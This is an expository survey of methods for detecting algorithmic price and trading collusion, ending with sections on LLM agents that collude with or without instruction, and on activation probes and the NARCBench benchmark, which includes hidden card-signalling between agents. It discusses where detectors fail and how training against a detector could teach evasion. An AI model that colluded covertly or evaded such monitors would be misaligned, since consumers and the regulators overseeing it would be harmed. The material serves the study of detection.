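An outside regulator can compare prices before and after firms adopt pricing software. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) did this for German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. According to the summary in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024), the main finding was that prices in markets with two stations rose substantially after both switched from manual to algorithmic pricing. Sivachandran and Paleja describe the same result as a rise in margins, the difference between price and cost. Margins are the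 better measure because every station's costs go up when oil prices rise, and a test based on prices alone could mistake the resulting increase in petrol prices for collusion.

The regulator also needs to compare these markets with ones where neither station switched to the software. Suppose that margins rise from 8 to 11 cents a litre where both stations switch, and from 8 to 9 cents where neither does. Only the extra 2 cents can be due to the software. Markets where just one station switches help distinguish collusion from better demand prediction, which could raise a station's margin whatever its competitor uses. But stations choose when to switch, and if they switch when they expect business to improve, their margins might have risen anyway.

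Margins measure the harm to customers but not its cause, which could be learned collusion or a shared software supplier that passes information between competitors. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) cites a study by Calder-Wang and Kim that links shared rental-pricing software to higher rents in American apartment buildings during economic recoveries. In such a market, higher rents would not show that any program had learned to collude.

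### One firm's records: the regret audit

Regret is the extra profit per round that a firm could have earned by charging different prices while its rivals' prices stayed the same. Hartline and colleagues argue that a competitive firm's regret should shrink towards zero as it learns the best reply to its market. Their audit flags a firm whose regret stays high and needs only that firm's records.

Their example has two sellers with unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2. Each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1 and buys the one whose value exceeds its price by more, or neither if both cost more than the buyer thinks they are worth. The Nash prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose the sellers charge 0.60 and 0.65 instead. The table shows what the first seller would earn at other prices if the second stayed at 0.65.

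| First seller's price | Share of buyers | Profit if its cost is 0.1 | Profit if its cost is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.439 | 0.1755 | 0.0878 |
| 0.55 | 0.389 | 0.1749 | 0.0972 |
| 0.60 | 0.339 | 0.1694 | 0.1016 |
| 0.65 | 0.289 | 0.1588 | 0.1011 |

With its true cost of 0.1, the seller would have done best at 0.50, so its regret is 0.1755 − 0.1694 = 0.0061.

The calculation deliberately leaves out retaliation. A firm in a cartel held together by a trigger strategy therefore has high regret, because undercutting would have raised its profit in that round even if a price war had followed. A firm that prices high whatever its rival does, like Frick's PPO agents, also has high regret. The calculation is the same whether or not the high prices depend on a convention that only two particular partners share.

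### Why each price needs its own comparison

A simpler measure of regret compares a seller's profit with what it would have earned from the best single price. Hartline and colleagues show that a colluding seller could pass a test based on that measure. In their example, one seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. This earns it 0.178 a round, slightly more than the 0.177 it could earn from the best single price, so it seems to have no regret.

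The audit instead uses *calibrated regret*, which has the auditor look for a better replacement for each price separately. Replacing 0.66 with 0.60, while still charging 0.30 to the low-value buyers, would raise the seller's profit by 0.013. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) prove that the simpler measure, regret against the best single price, can fail even when neither seller has private information. One seller can induce a common type of learning algorithm to charge high prices in a constant fraction of rounds while both sellers' regret by this measure shrinks to zero.

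Calibrated regret also allows for honest reactions to shared information. Hotels in a business district may all charge more on weekdays because they know demand is higher then. Their prices move together, but each price can still be the best reply to that day's demand. Shared changes in cost are harder to handle because the audit assumes a firm's cost is constant. A petrol station whose wholesale price changes every day might charge the right price each time and still show regret at any single assumed cost.

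### Estimating sales at prices the firm did not charge

A firm's records show how much it sold at the price it charged, but not what it would have sold at other prices. Hartline and colleagues estimate those sales from the firm's own random price experiments, which requires the firm to log the probability of each price. Suppose the firm charges 0.50 with a probability of 2 per cent and would sell 0.44 units at that price. The auditor enters 0.44 / 0.02 = 22 in each round when the firm charges 0.50, and 0 in every other round. Each entry is far from the true value, but on average they come to 0.02 × 22 = 0.44.

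This requires the firm to have some chance of charging every possible price in every round. The 2025 version drops that requirement and instead uses pessimistic assumptions about prices the firm never charges. The auditor assumes that the firm would have sold as much at such a price as at the next lower price it does charge. If it charges no lower price, the auditor assumes that everyone would have bought.

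A seller can therefore fail the test even if it competes. If the first seller always charges its Nash price of 0.50, it earns 0.16. The auditor has to assume that every buyer would have bought at 0.45, for a profit of 0.35, so the seller appears to have a regret of 0.19. To pass, the seller would have to try lower prices occasionally. Hartline and colleagues accept this because they think firms should have to show that they are competitive. They also accept that a firm with a poor algorithm may fail, since better algorithms are readily available.

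The audit also adds a margin for statistical error, which can be far larger than a seller's profit. Hartline and colleagues simulated Q-learners without memory for a million rounds, with 19 possible prices and random exploration in 1 per cent of rounds. At 95 per cent confidence, their formula gives an error margin of about 150, while the first seller earns about 0.17 a round. No seller could pass the full audit with so little data. The formula describes the worst case, and Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the method is best suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

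Another problem, which affects even the estimates without the margin, is that the auditor may not know a seller's true cost. The audit therefore uses whichever plausible cost gives the lowest regret. The simulated sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, it would pass if the auditor considered 0.3 plausible. Its regret is lower at that cost because 0.60 is then the best price, as the last column of the table shows. Any cost between about 0.21 and 0.31 would also make 0.60 the best price. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the market, or requiring outside suppliers of pricing software to log the costs that their customers enter.

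### The algorithm itself: retraining one agent

Checking an algorithm's inputs may not be enough to tell whether it can collude. The economist Joseph Harrington suggested that, in a market as simple as the one Calvano and colleagues simulated, a regulator could prohibit algorithms that base their prices on a rival's past prices. Matteo Courthoud tested this idea in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, using a version of the same market with five possible prices and more similar products. He let each Q-learner see only its own last price, but over 100 runs, prices still ended up closer to the monopoly level than to the Nash level.

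Courthoud attributes this to self-punishment. After cutting its price, an agent lowered it further and lost money, even though its rival did not react. The agent would have earned more if it had kept undercutting, but it had little chance to learn that because it rarely explored for two rounds in a row late in training.

In Courthoud's retraining test, the examiner freezes the rival's policy, resets the agent's exploration to its starting level and lets the agent learn again. If the agent then earns more than before, it has found a way to exploit its rival. Retrained agents earned more against colluding rivals, whether they saw only their own prices or their rivals' prices too. They found no better strategy against a rival that always charged the Nash price.

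That control is easy to pass because a constant Nash price leaves nothing to exploit. Two learners that compete imperfectly might also leave room for improvement, and the test would then falsely indicate collusion. Costs that both firms face should be less of a problem, as long as the retrained agent faces the same costs as before.

The test works best against collusion with weak threats. Against a trigger strategy in the prisoner's dilemma, a patient agent does best by keeping its price high. A retrained agent would return to that price and earn no more than before, so the test would miss the collusion. If the rival always prices high, a retrained agent can earn 5 a round instead of 3 by cutting its price, which the test would detect. The test suits the Q-learners that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied, because nearly all of them could have earned more against their partners, but algorithms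 that learned more thoroughly could pass.

Retraining in a live market would be expensive, and every other firm would have to stop learning in the meantime. Courthoud therefore also tried using one firm's records. For each combination of state and price, he took the most recent profit and the state that followed, then computed the best policy for a market that behaved that way. The new policies set more competitive prices when the firms had been colluding. The gain in profit was noisy for agents that saw only their own prices and not significant for agents that also saw their rival's, probably because a single past observation did not predict the rival's behaviour well. A regulator with only records would have to rely on the change in prices and could not check whether the new policy earned more.

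Testing an algorithm outside the market also means assuming that it behaves the same way in the test as in use. Hartline and colleagues warn that a firm could hide collusion from an examiner, much as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. They add that an examiner can try only a small share of the inputs a complex algorithm might receive.

### The learned policies: strategy graphs

An examiner who has all the firms' frozen policies can map how they behave together in what Eschenbaum and Meylahn call a strategy graph. Each point is a state, such as a pair of last-round prices, and an arrow leads from it to the state that the policies produce next. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used the same kind of arrows to find attractors and their basins, but Eschenbaum and Meylahn ask whether the pattern of arrows can reveal collusion to someone who does not know which prices are high.

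Two of their measures work best. The *attractor in-degree* is the number of states with an arrow leading directly into the attractor, averaged over its states if the attractor is a cycle. The *maximum betweenness* is the largest number of states whose paths to the attractor pass through any one state outside it, counting that state as well. If firms punish a deviation and then return to high prices, most paths should go through a punishment state, and few should lead straight to the attractor. When the graph has separate parts, Eschenbaum and Meylahn measure only the largest.

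The prisoner's dilemma has just four states, which makes the measures easy to work out:

| Policy that both firms follow | Attractor in the largest part | In-degree | Maximum betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always price low | Both low | 4 | 1 |
| Always price high | Both high | 4 | 1 |
| Permanent trigger strategy | Both low | 3 | 1 |
| Pavlov | Both high | 2 | 3 |

The method distinguishes the Pavlov strategy, because every deviation leads to a round in which both firms price low before they return to the high price. It does not detect two firms that always price high, because their graph is the same as that of two firms that always compete. It also misses the permanent trigger strategy. Both firms can price high forever under that strategy, but no other state leads back to that outcome, so it forms a separate part of the graph that the measures do not cover.

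Eschenbaum and Meylahn developed the measures from a pricing game with three prices, for which they could list all 101 equilibria.

| Main outcome | Equilibria | Average in-degree | Average maximum betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash price | 28 | 6.75 | 1.00 |
| Middle price | 48 | 4.33 | 5.33 |
| Monopoly price | 25 | 2.48 | 7.52 |

The separation is less impressive than it looks because, as Eschenbaum and Meylahn point out, 27 of the 28 equilibria in the top row contain a hidden collusive outcome protected by permanent punishment. The table therefore mostly compares collusion that resumes after punishment with collusion that does not, and only one equilibrium in it is purely competitive.

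The results for learned policies are better evidence. Eschenbaum and Meylahn trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learners with 15 possible prices and discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95. The profit gain had a correlation of 0.67 with maximum betweenness and −0.67 with in-degree, so each measure alone accounts for a little under half of the variation in profit gain. Among pairs with a discount factor of 0.95 and a profit gain above 80 per cent, the median maximum betweenness was 223 out of a possible 224. Permanent triggers were rare among the learned policies, so missing them mattered less than it would for policies written by a person.

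Eschenbaum and Meylahn also re-matched policies from separate runs at the same discount factor, and the average profit gain fell from 65 to 14 per cent. Across all pairs, original and re-matched, betweenness still had a correlation of 0.69 with the profit gain. The graph can therefore reflect a convention that only one pair shares, if the examiner has both partners' policies.

Firms that don't collude can also produce bottlenecks. Suppose two firms in the same market, with the same 15 prices, each charge whatever would earn the most against the rival's last price. They end up at the Nash prices, but only 9 of the 225 states lead there directly, and the paths from 82 states pass through the same state. If both firms instead always charge the Nash price, the Nash state has an in-degree of 225 and the maximum betweenness is 1. A moderate bottleneck may therefore mean only that firms need a few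 rounds to adjust to each other.

The graph is more complicated when prices also depend on a shared cost. The examiner has to include the cost in the state. Since the policies do not determine the next cost, a state may have several arrows leading out of it instead of one. The number of states also grows quickly with the number of firms and the length of memory. With 15 prices and one round of memory, there are 225 states for two firms and 3,375 for three. With two rounds of memory, there are 50,625 for two firms.

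### Reactions to cooperation and defection

With access to the policies, an examiner can also compute Sivachandran and Paleja's total variation distance, which runs from 0 for an agent that never reacts to a rival's defection to 1 for one that always acts differently after it. Their proof puts the distance for any punishment scheme at no less than

(1 − δ) Δ / (r_max − r_min),

where δ is the discount factor, Δ is what the punishment costs the firm that deviated, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible profits in one round. In the prisoner's dilemma, undercutting gains 2, so a punishment that only just deters it costs 2. Profits range from 0 to 5. With a discount factor of 0.95, the minimum distance is 0.05 × 2 / 5 = 0.02. For patient firms, the proof therefore guarantees only a very small signal, although an actual trigger strategy has a distance of 1.

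The distance also does not measure the size of a reaction. A firm that always answers a price cut by lowering its own price one step scores 1, the same as a firm that starts a full price war. The proof that competitive firms score 0 covers only firms that charge a constant Nash price, not those that follow a rival's price cuts.

Shared costs can cause a false alarm even when firms ignore each other. Suppose two firms each charge 10 when their common cost is high and 8 when it is low, and the cost stays the same between rounds 90 per cent of the time. A firm then charges 8 in 90 per cent of rounds after its rival charged 8 but only 10 per cent of rounds after its rival charged 10, so the distance is 0.8. Comparing only rounds with the same current cost would reduce it to 0, much as conditioning on a public event corrects mutual information.

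Firms that always charge high prices score 0, so the measure misses them. It also misses Courthoud's agents that see only their own prices, because each punishes itself and neither reacts to the other. The measure detects a convention between two particular partners only if the convention makes them react to each other's prices.

### Training agents not to retaliate

Sivachandran and Paleja also use the distance to prevent collusion. During training, they multiply it by a weight λ and subtract the result from each agent's reward. They count a price as a defection if it is below the median of recent prices. They prove that if λ is large enough, no collusive equilibrium that relies on punishment can remain a resting point of the learning process.

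Agents that no longer punish each other can still settle on high prices. Sivachandran and Paleja therefore add to the training data invented experiences in which an agent undercuts its rival and the rival does not retaliate. They calculate the profit for these experiences from the demand formula, which a real firm might not know. Their method resembles synchronous updating, where a Q-learner also learns from prices it did not charge.

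In Calvano and colleagues' market, the average profit gain fell from 88 per cent without the intervention to 0.3 per cent with a weight of λ = 0.2. A weight of 0.05 had little effect, and 0.1 worked only partly. The penalty alone reduced collusion somewhat, and the invented experiences alone hardly reduced it, so the result depended on both. With three firms, a weight of 0.5 was needed to bring the profit gain close to zero. The method also substantially reduced collusion between deep Q-networks.

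The proof does not explain the success at λ = 0.2. It requires λ to exceed the range of possible one-round profits divided by the minimum distance, and that distance cannot be more than 1. Profits in this market range from about 0.09 to 0.42, so λ would have to be above about 0.33, and much higher if the minimum distance were small. Training against a detector could also teach agents to collude in ways that the detector misses, such as punishing themselves. This does not seem to have happened in the two-firm experiments, because prices fell almost exactly to the Nash level. If a regulator required such training, it would need a different test, such as the regret audit, to check the result.

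### How the tests compare

| Test | Trigger strategies | Conventions between particular partners | Unconditional high prices | Honest response to shared costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margins before and after adoption | Detects if margins rise | Detects if margins rise | Detects if margins rise | Passes if the comparison markets face the same costs |
| Regret audit | Detects | Detects if prices are high | Detects | May fail, because it assumes a constant cost |
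| Retraining | Misses effective threats | Detects if a partner is exploitable | Detects | Should pass if costs stay the same |
| Strategy graph | Detects if firms forgive, misses permanent punishment | Detects if returns pass through a bottleneck | Misses | Hard to apply unless costs are part of the state |
| Total variation distance | Detects | Detects if partners react to each other | Misses | False alarm unless the examiner holds costs constant |

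### What a court requires

None of these tests proves an agreement, which American competition law has required. Hartline and colleagues recount that the Supreme Court in 1993 described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful", and that a 2015 appeal ruling on text-message prices also held that it does not by itself violate the Sherman Act. Courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, but parallel prices are not enough without further evidence that tends to rule out independent decisions. In a 1988 case, Judge Stephen Breyer explained the reluctance to go further by saying that a court can hardly order a firm to set its prices without regard to how its competitors will react. The Justice Department's 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, a supplier of rental-pricing software, fits this approach because it alleges that landlords used the software to share confidential information.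 Prosecutors would have no such exchange to cite if algorithms learned to keep prices high merely by observing the market. San Francisco avoided the problem by banning the use of algorithms to set rents, whether or not they collude. Hartline and colleagues propose a narrower rule that would make it a violation for a pricing algorithm to fail their audit. Eschenbaum and Meylahn regard strategy graphs only as a way to decide where to investigate further, since a graph cannot establish agreement, intent or harm.

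## Trading agents: learned restraint in financial markets

Competing sellers can usually see each other's prices, so they quickly notice when one undercuts the others. Traders in a financial market often see only the market price, which also moves when other people happen to buy or sell. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studied whether Q-learning traders could still learn to hold back their trading at other people's expense.

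### A market in which restraint pays

Their market extends a standard model by the economist Albert Kyle. In each round, a few informed traders learn what an asset will be worth when the round ends, and each places an order to buy or sell. Noise traders also place orders, for reasons unconnected with the asset's value, such as needing cash. A market maker sees only the sum of these orders and sets one price for everyone. Heavy buying suggests good news, so the market maker raises the price by λ for every unit of net buying. A trader who buys x units of an asset that is worth v more than usual earns

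(v − λy) x,

where y is the sum of all orders. Suppose that v is 24, λ is 1, there are two informed traders, and the noise traders' orders cancel out.

| Orders | Price rise | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both buy 8 | 16 | 64 | 64 |
| Both buy 6 | 12 | 72 | 72 |
| The first buys 9, the second buys 6 | 15 | 81 | 54 |

In the Nash equilibrium, each trader buys 8. Both earn more if each buys 6, because the price rises less, but then either could earn 9 more by buying 9 instead. This is the same incentive to deviate as in price setting, and a trigger strategy can deter it if the discount factor is at least 9/17, or about 0.53.

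If the market maker breaks even on average, the informed traders' extra profit comes from the noise traders. Tran and Yu's formulas for Kyle's model imply that noise traders lose 6 per cent more to a two-trader cartel than to two competing traders, because each random order moves the price further. Collusion also hurts anyone who uses the price to judge the asset's value. In the example, the price reflects half of the good news under the cartel and two-thirds under competition. Dou and colleagues likewise find that stronger collusion makes prices less informative and the market less liquid.

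The model also includes a group of investors who ignore news, buying when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and selling when it is above. When there are many of these investors, the price moves in almost fixed proportion to the other orders. When there are few, it stays close to the market maker's best guess of the asset's value.

In the main simulations, two Q-learners choose among 15 order sizes. Each sees the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price, but not the other's orders. Training continues until neither learner has changed its preferred orders for a million rounds, which takes between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. In a wide range of markets, the learners end up trading less than they would at the Nash outcome, for one of two reasons.

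### Why trigger strategies need low noise

When there was little noise and many investors ignored news, the learners developed something close to a trigger strategy. They placed small orders when the last price had moved only moderately with the asset's value, and large orders when it had moved sharply.

Dou and colleagues explain how this can develop without any planning. Early in training, rivals trade at random and large orders look best, so both learners adopt them. Prices then move sharply, and the profit from large orders falls. By exploring occasionally, each learner finds that small orders pay better after a moderate price move. Once both place small orders after moderate moves, prices keep moving moderately, so both continue to place small orders. After a sharp move, both still favor large orders, and this reaction serves as the punishment.

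Noise undermines the strategy because cartel members can no longer infer from a large price move that someone cheated. In the simulated market with many investors who ignore news, one unit of net buying raises the price by about 0.002. When the asset's value is one standard deviation above average, a cartel member should buy 125 units, and the most profitable way to cheat is to buy 187.5. The extra 62.5 units are unmistakable in the low-noise market, where the noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of 0.1. In the high-noise market, the standard deviation is 100, so the extra units are within the normal variation in those orders.

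Suppose that traders in the high-noise market return to competition permanently whenever total orders exceed the expected level by two standard deviations of noise. This happens in 2.3 per cent of rounds if nobody cheats and 8.5 per cent if someone does. The profits in the table show that the cartel earns 8 more per round than competition. With a discount factor of 0.95 and the risk of a false alarm in every round, the present value of this extra profit is 8 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.977), or about 111. Cheating raises the risk of losing it by 6.2 percentage points, an expected loss of about 6.5, but immediately gains 9, so cheating is profitable. A lower threshold catches more cheats but also ends more cartels in which nobody has cheated, and even the best threshold raises the expected loss only to about 8.3. This calculation assumes that the asset's surprise is the same size every round. Dou and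 colleagues prove more generally that trigger strategies cannot sustain collusion when there is too much noise.

They also prove that these strategies fail when few investors ignore news, no matter how little noise there is. Informed traders then depend on the noise to hide their orders, so they trade less when there is less noise. Tran and Yu calculate that in Kyle's original model, with two traders and an asset value one standard deviation from average, cheating changes total orders by only a quarter of the noise's standard deviation.

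Tran and Yu told two language-model traders to keep their orders small and to punish each other if total orders looked too large. Noise triggered the punishment so often that the pair traded 39 per cent more than agreed, and a real deviation had no clear effect. Traders with similar instructions did punish deviations when they could see each other's orders.

### Restraint that comes from bad luck

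In noisy markets, the learners still traded cautiously, but because of what Dou and colleagues call over-pruning, not punishment. A learner that loses money on a large order may stop placing large orders and so never learn that the loss was only bad luck.

Suppose a trader chooses between buying 9 and buying 6 while its rival always buys 6. The asset is again worth 24 more than usual. The noise traders either buy 12 or sell 12, with equal probability. Buying 9 loses 27 if they buy and earns 189 if they sell, an average of 81. Buying 6 earns 0 if they buy and 144 if they sell, an average of 72. The trader considers only its current profit, has a learning rate of 0.5, and starts with the correct averages in its table. In each of the rounds below, the noise traders happen to buy.

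| Event (invented numbers) | Estimate for buying 9 | Estimate for buying 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 81 | 72 |
| Buys 9 and loses 27 | 27 | 72 |
| Buys 6 and earns 0 | 27 | 36 |
| Buys 6 and earns 0 | 27 | 18 |
| Buys 9 again and loses 27 | 0 | 18 |

The estimate for buying 6 always stays above 0 because that order never loses money, so the trader will now buy 9 only when it explores, even though buying 9 earns more on average. If the first order had instead earned 189, its estimate would have risen too high, to 135, but the trader would have kept buying 9 and later results would have corrected the estimate. In this example, a trader that never explored would eventually get stuck on the smaller order and could never get stuck on the larger one.

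Exploration can correct the mistake, but a single trial in a noisy market reveals little, and exploration fades during training. Large orders are more vulnerable to the mistake because noise changes their profits more. If both traders abandon them, each earns 72 instead of 64, although neither has learned anything about the other. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a 2026 review, warns that a market that copes well with independent errors may not cope with errors that similar learning agents share.

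Tran and Yu found the same bias in a Q-learner that had no rival. With a learning rate of 0.15, it traded about a third less than it should have. The shortfall disappeared when they also updated the estimates for orders it had not placed, as in synchronous updating.

They then trained pairs of Q-learners, whose orders ended up 86 per cent of the way from the Nash level to the cartel level. When one trader deviated to its most profitable order, the other did not react, and the deviation gained 23 per cent of a round's Nash profit. Learners that cared only about the current round held back even more, so fear of retaliation cannot explain the result. In a low-noise market like Dou and colleagues', rivals reacted slightly, but deviating still gained about 1 per cent of a round's Nash profit. This only weakly supports the claim that triggers enforce restraint there.

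The two explanations also predict different responses to changes in the market. The predictions in this table come from Dou and colleagues, whose simulation results broadly match the predictions.

| Change | Restraint through triggers | Restraint through over-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| More noise | Weakens | Strengthens |
| More patient traders | Strengthens | Hardly changes |
| More informed traders | Weakens | Weakens |

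If an investigator can retrain the traders with more noise, the result would therefore give a clue to the cause of their restraint. Testing with more traders would not help, because both kinds of restraint weaken as traders are added.

Whether over-pruning counts as collusion is disputed. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues say that their traders have no agreement or intent. That definition would exclude all tacit collusion, including trigger strategies. The objection is stronger against over-pruning, which Calvano and colleagues would call spurious collusion. Han (2022), in *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers*, avoids the word "collusion" for a similar case, in which Q-learning market makers earn more than competitive profits but cannot punish each other because they have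 no memory.

### Training language models and testing for enforcement

Tran and Yu built a test for enforcement and used it to study what language models learn from reward. They trained small open models, mainly versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, in Kyle's trading market and in Calvano and colleagues' pricing market. The prompt described the market in plain words and showed the last eight rounds, but did not mention collusion or punishment.

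Training used group relative policy optimisation, running eight sessions at a time with the same random events. The method compared the profit that followed each action with the average for the same round across the eight sessions, then made the better actions more likely. Later profits counted with a discount factor of 0.9, except in the short-sighted controls, where they did not count at all. Each session lasted 16 rounds, and a typical run covered about 100,000 rounds.

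Tran and Yu test a trained pair of agents by copying a running market, including each agent's history and all future random numbers. They force one agent to deviate for one round in the copy, then let both versions continue. Any later difference in the rival's behaviour between the two versions comes from the deviation, apart from small technical variations in how the models run.

In the pricing market, a response counts as enforcement only if it exceeds the competitive reaction and the price cut loses money. Under competition, a trader in Kyle's market has no reason to react, because each round has a new asset value. The main limitation is that the examiner needs a market that can be copied.

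The smallest model, trained against copies of itself, learned habits that did not depend on what its rival did. In one trading market, it learned to place orders equal to the asset value shown in its prompt. The Nash order there was 1.41 times the value and the cartel order 1.06 times, so the model seemed to collude, and it earned 15 per cent more than the Nash profit. In a second run with half as much noise, it learned the same habit, but the Nash order was 0.71 times the value and the model earned 30 per cent of the Nash profit. It also traded the same way when it had no rival.

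Tran and Yu also trained trading models against a scripted rival that punished large orders for three rounds. The models learned to keep their orders small to avoid punishment. When one of them was paired with its own copy, it traded almost exactly like a cartel member, but neither copy reacted when the other placed a larger order, so the model had not learned to punish.

### Prices before and after training

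The choice of training partner made a similar difference in the pricing market, where each firm's cost is 1. The table shows the smallest model's results when paired with a copy of itself, before training and after the first training run with each partner. Profits and gains are relative to the Nash profit for one round.

| Training | Usual price | Profit | Share of a 10% cut that the rival follows | Gain from the cut |
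|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.60 | 0.13 | 0.00 | Not reported |
| Against copies of itself | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Against tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Against a cheating rival | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The untrained model charged so much that it sold very little. Against copies of itself, it learned to add 0.50 to its cost, which happened to be close to the Nash markup of 0.47. When Tran and Yu multiplied all money amounts by ten, it still added 0.50, although the Nash markup was now 4.73. The price cut lost money in this case only because the price was already near the Nash level.

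By training against tit-for-tat, the model learned that undercutting was unprofitable. But tit-for-tat never undercuts first, so the model had no experience of responding to being undercut. Two copies of the trained model could therefore undercut each other without provoking a reaction.

The cheating rival cut the monopoly price by 10 to 25 per cent in about half of all rounds. The model learned to match these cuts, which won back customers in the next round. A costly price war would have stopped the cheating for ten rounds and earned more overall, but the model almost never tried one, doing so only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities in each of nine runs. Larger untrained models, with up to 32 billion parameters, hardly tried it either. Table-based Q-learners, which try every price, learned to use price wars in 49 of 50 runs, but needed thirty times as much experience.

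Tran and Yu then forced the model to answer one cheat in ten with a price war. It learned to start price wars by itself in all four runs, but in three of them it did so mostly in situations like the forced ones. Someone testing a trained agent by cutting the price from the wrong level or in the wrong round may therefore miss a punishment that the agent would use elsewhere.

Matching price cuts is also a weak way to enforce high prices. In three of the nine runs against the cheating rival, the copies kept prices high and fully matched a 10 per cent cut, but the cut was still profitable. Cuts of up to 5 per cent were profitable even in the first run, partly because the usual price was above the monopoly price.

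The verdict can also depend on how long the examiner watches. If two firms copy each other's last price, a price cut by one firm makes them swap prices every round. The firm that made the cut gains 0.395 in each round when it is cheaper and loses 0.434 in each round when it is more expensive. With a discount factor of 0.95, the cut earns that firm a net 0.20 over nine rounds but loses it 0.18 if the swapping continues forever.

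### Equal profits, different reactions

The pairs trained against tit-for-tat and those trained against the cheating rival both charge 2.00 in nearly every round, so an observer cannot tell them apart from market records. The difference appears when one firm is forced to cut its price from 2.00 to 1.80. In the next round, the other firm stays at 2.00 if it was trained against tit-for-tat, but also drops to 1.80 if it was trained against the cheating rival. A firm maximising its current profit would drop only to about 1.93.

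The test can also identify which agent in a mixed pair enforces the shared price. Tran and Yu put an agent trained against tit-for-tat in the same market as one trained against the cheating rival, and both charged 2.00. When the agent trained against tit-for-tat cut its price, it lost money because the other matched the cut for about five rounds. When the agent trained against the cheating rival cut its price, the other did not respond, and the cut was profitable.

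## Language-model agents: detectors built on instructed collusion and tried on emergent collusion

To get examples of collusion between language-model agents, researchers usually prompt some of the agents to collude, record what the agents do, and fit a detector to the recordings. They rarely use Tran and Yu's method of training the agents on reward. Instructed collusion is the language-model version of hand-crafted collusion, because a person chooses the colluders and their goal, so nearly every agent has a reliable label. But the detector may learn to recognise the instruction, which is absent when agents start colluding by themselves.

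### High prices without an instruction

Language models can collude on prices without being instructed to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents in Calvano and colleagues' two-firm market for 300 rounds. They prompted each agent to maximise its long-run profit. The agents could not communicate, and each saw only recent rounds and its own short notes. Lee (2026) reports in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that their prices quickly rose above the competitive level, by an amount that depended on seemingly harmless details of the prompt's wording. The agents' notes included concerns about price wars, although Lee cautions that a model's explanation may not reflect how it chose its price.

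The collusion was emergent, but it did not come from training on the market's profits, because these agents' weights did not change during the game. Q-learners needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to reach similar results.

Lee studied whether this also happens when competitors use different models. The market had four firms, a Nash price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. Lee took the cheapest models from four providers (versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek) and kept their reasoning to a minimum. Lee ran each of 11 combinations 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. When all four firms used the same model, the profit gain was 79 per cent for Claude, 72 per cent for Gemini and 24 per cent for DeepSeek.

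The GPT firms were not competing, even though they had no profit gain. Their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled. Under Lee's demand formula, four firms that all charge 2.70 earn 0.083 each, almost the same as the 0.082 they earn at the Nash price. A regulator looking only at profits could mistake very high prices for competition.

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Only markets with one firm of each model were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini opened with the highest prices, and mixed markets that included it were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models. But Gemini earned less than Claude and DeepSeek in mixed markets, because they priced a few cents below it. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts, so forcing a single price cut would usually reveal no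 punishment by the firm that had raised prices.

### Scoring an agent from its activations

Rose and colleagues detect collusion with *probes*, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. They record the activations at the end of each agent's public messages, in five layers near the middle of the network. After rescaling the activations, they fit a logistic regression that separates instructed colluders from honest agents. The regression gives each activation a weight, and the weights together define a direction, d. A new agent with rescaled activations z gets the score

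s = z · d,

which is the sum of its activations multiplied by their weights. A higher score means that the agent's activations look more like a colluder's. As a check, Rose and colleagues fitted a probe to two random halves of the honest agents, and it could not tell them apart.

The next step is to combine the scores of all the agents in a group. In the main experiments there are four agents, two of whom collude. Rose and colleagues try five methods:

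- *Peak suspicion* takes the highest score.
- *Deception split* subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.
- The *asymmetry probe* is a second classifier that uses the scores' average, variance and range, along with the deception split.
- *Sorted concatenation* puts the agents in order of score and trains a classifier on their full activations.
- *Activation alignment* measures how similar the agents' activations are to each other, without using the scores.

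An example with invented scores shows why the choice matters.

| Group | Scores | Peak suspicion | Deception split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two colluders, two honest agents | 2.0, 1.6, 0.2, −0.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Four honest agents on an unfamiliar task | 2.2, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

If an unfamiliar task raises every agent's score, peak suspicion gives a false alarm and deception split does not. But four colluders could produce the same scores as the second group, and deception split would then miss them. Rose and colleagues show that each method follows from a standard statistical test under particular assumptions about the scores, and they know of no test that is best in every case.

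### Instructed collusion in NARCBench

Rose and colleagues built a benchmark, NARCBench, to test whether the probes work outside the setting they were trained in. The training part, Core, has 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents chooses between two options. In one, a hospital committee decides which of two patients receives a liver, and two members have secret instructions to favour the patient with the weaker medical case. Each scenario also has a control run in which all four are honest. Rose and colleagues kept only the 36 collusion runs in which both colluders visibly coordinated and voted as instructed.

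The other two parts test the probes on new tasks without retraining. Transfer has 72 runs in six settings, including code review, stock recommendations and news editing. Stego has 40 runs of a blackjack game. In half of them, two players secretly share information about the cards.

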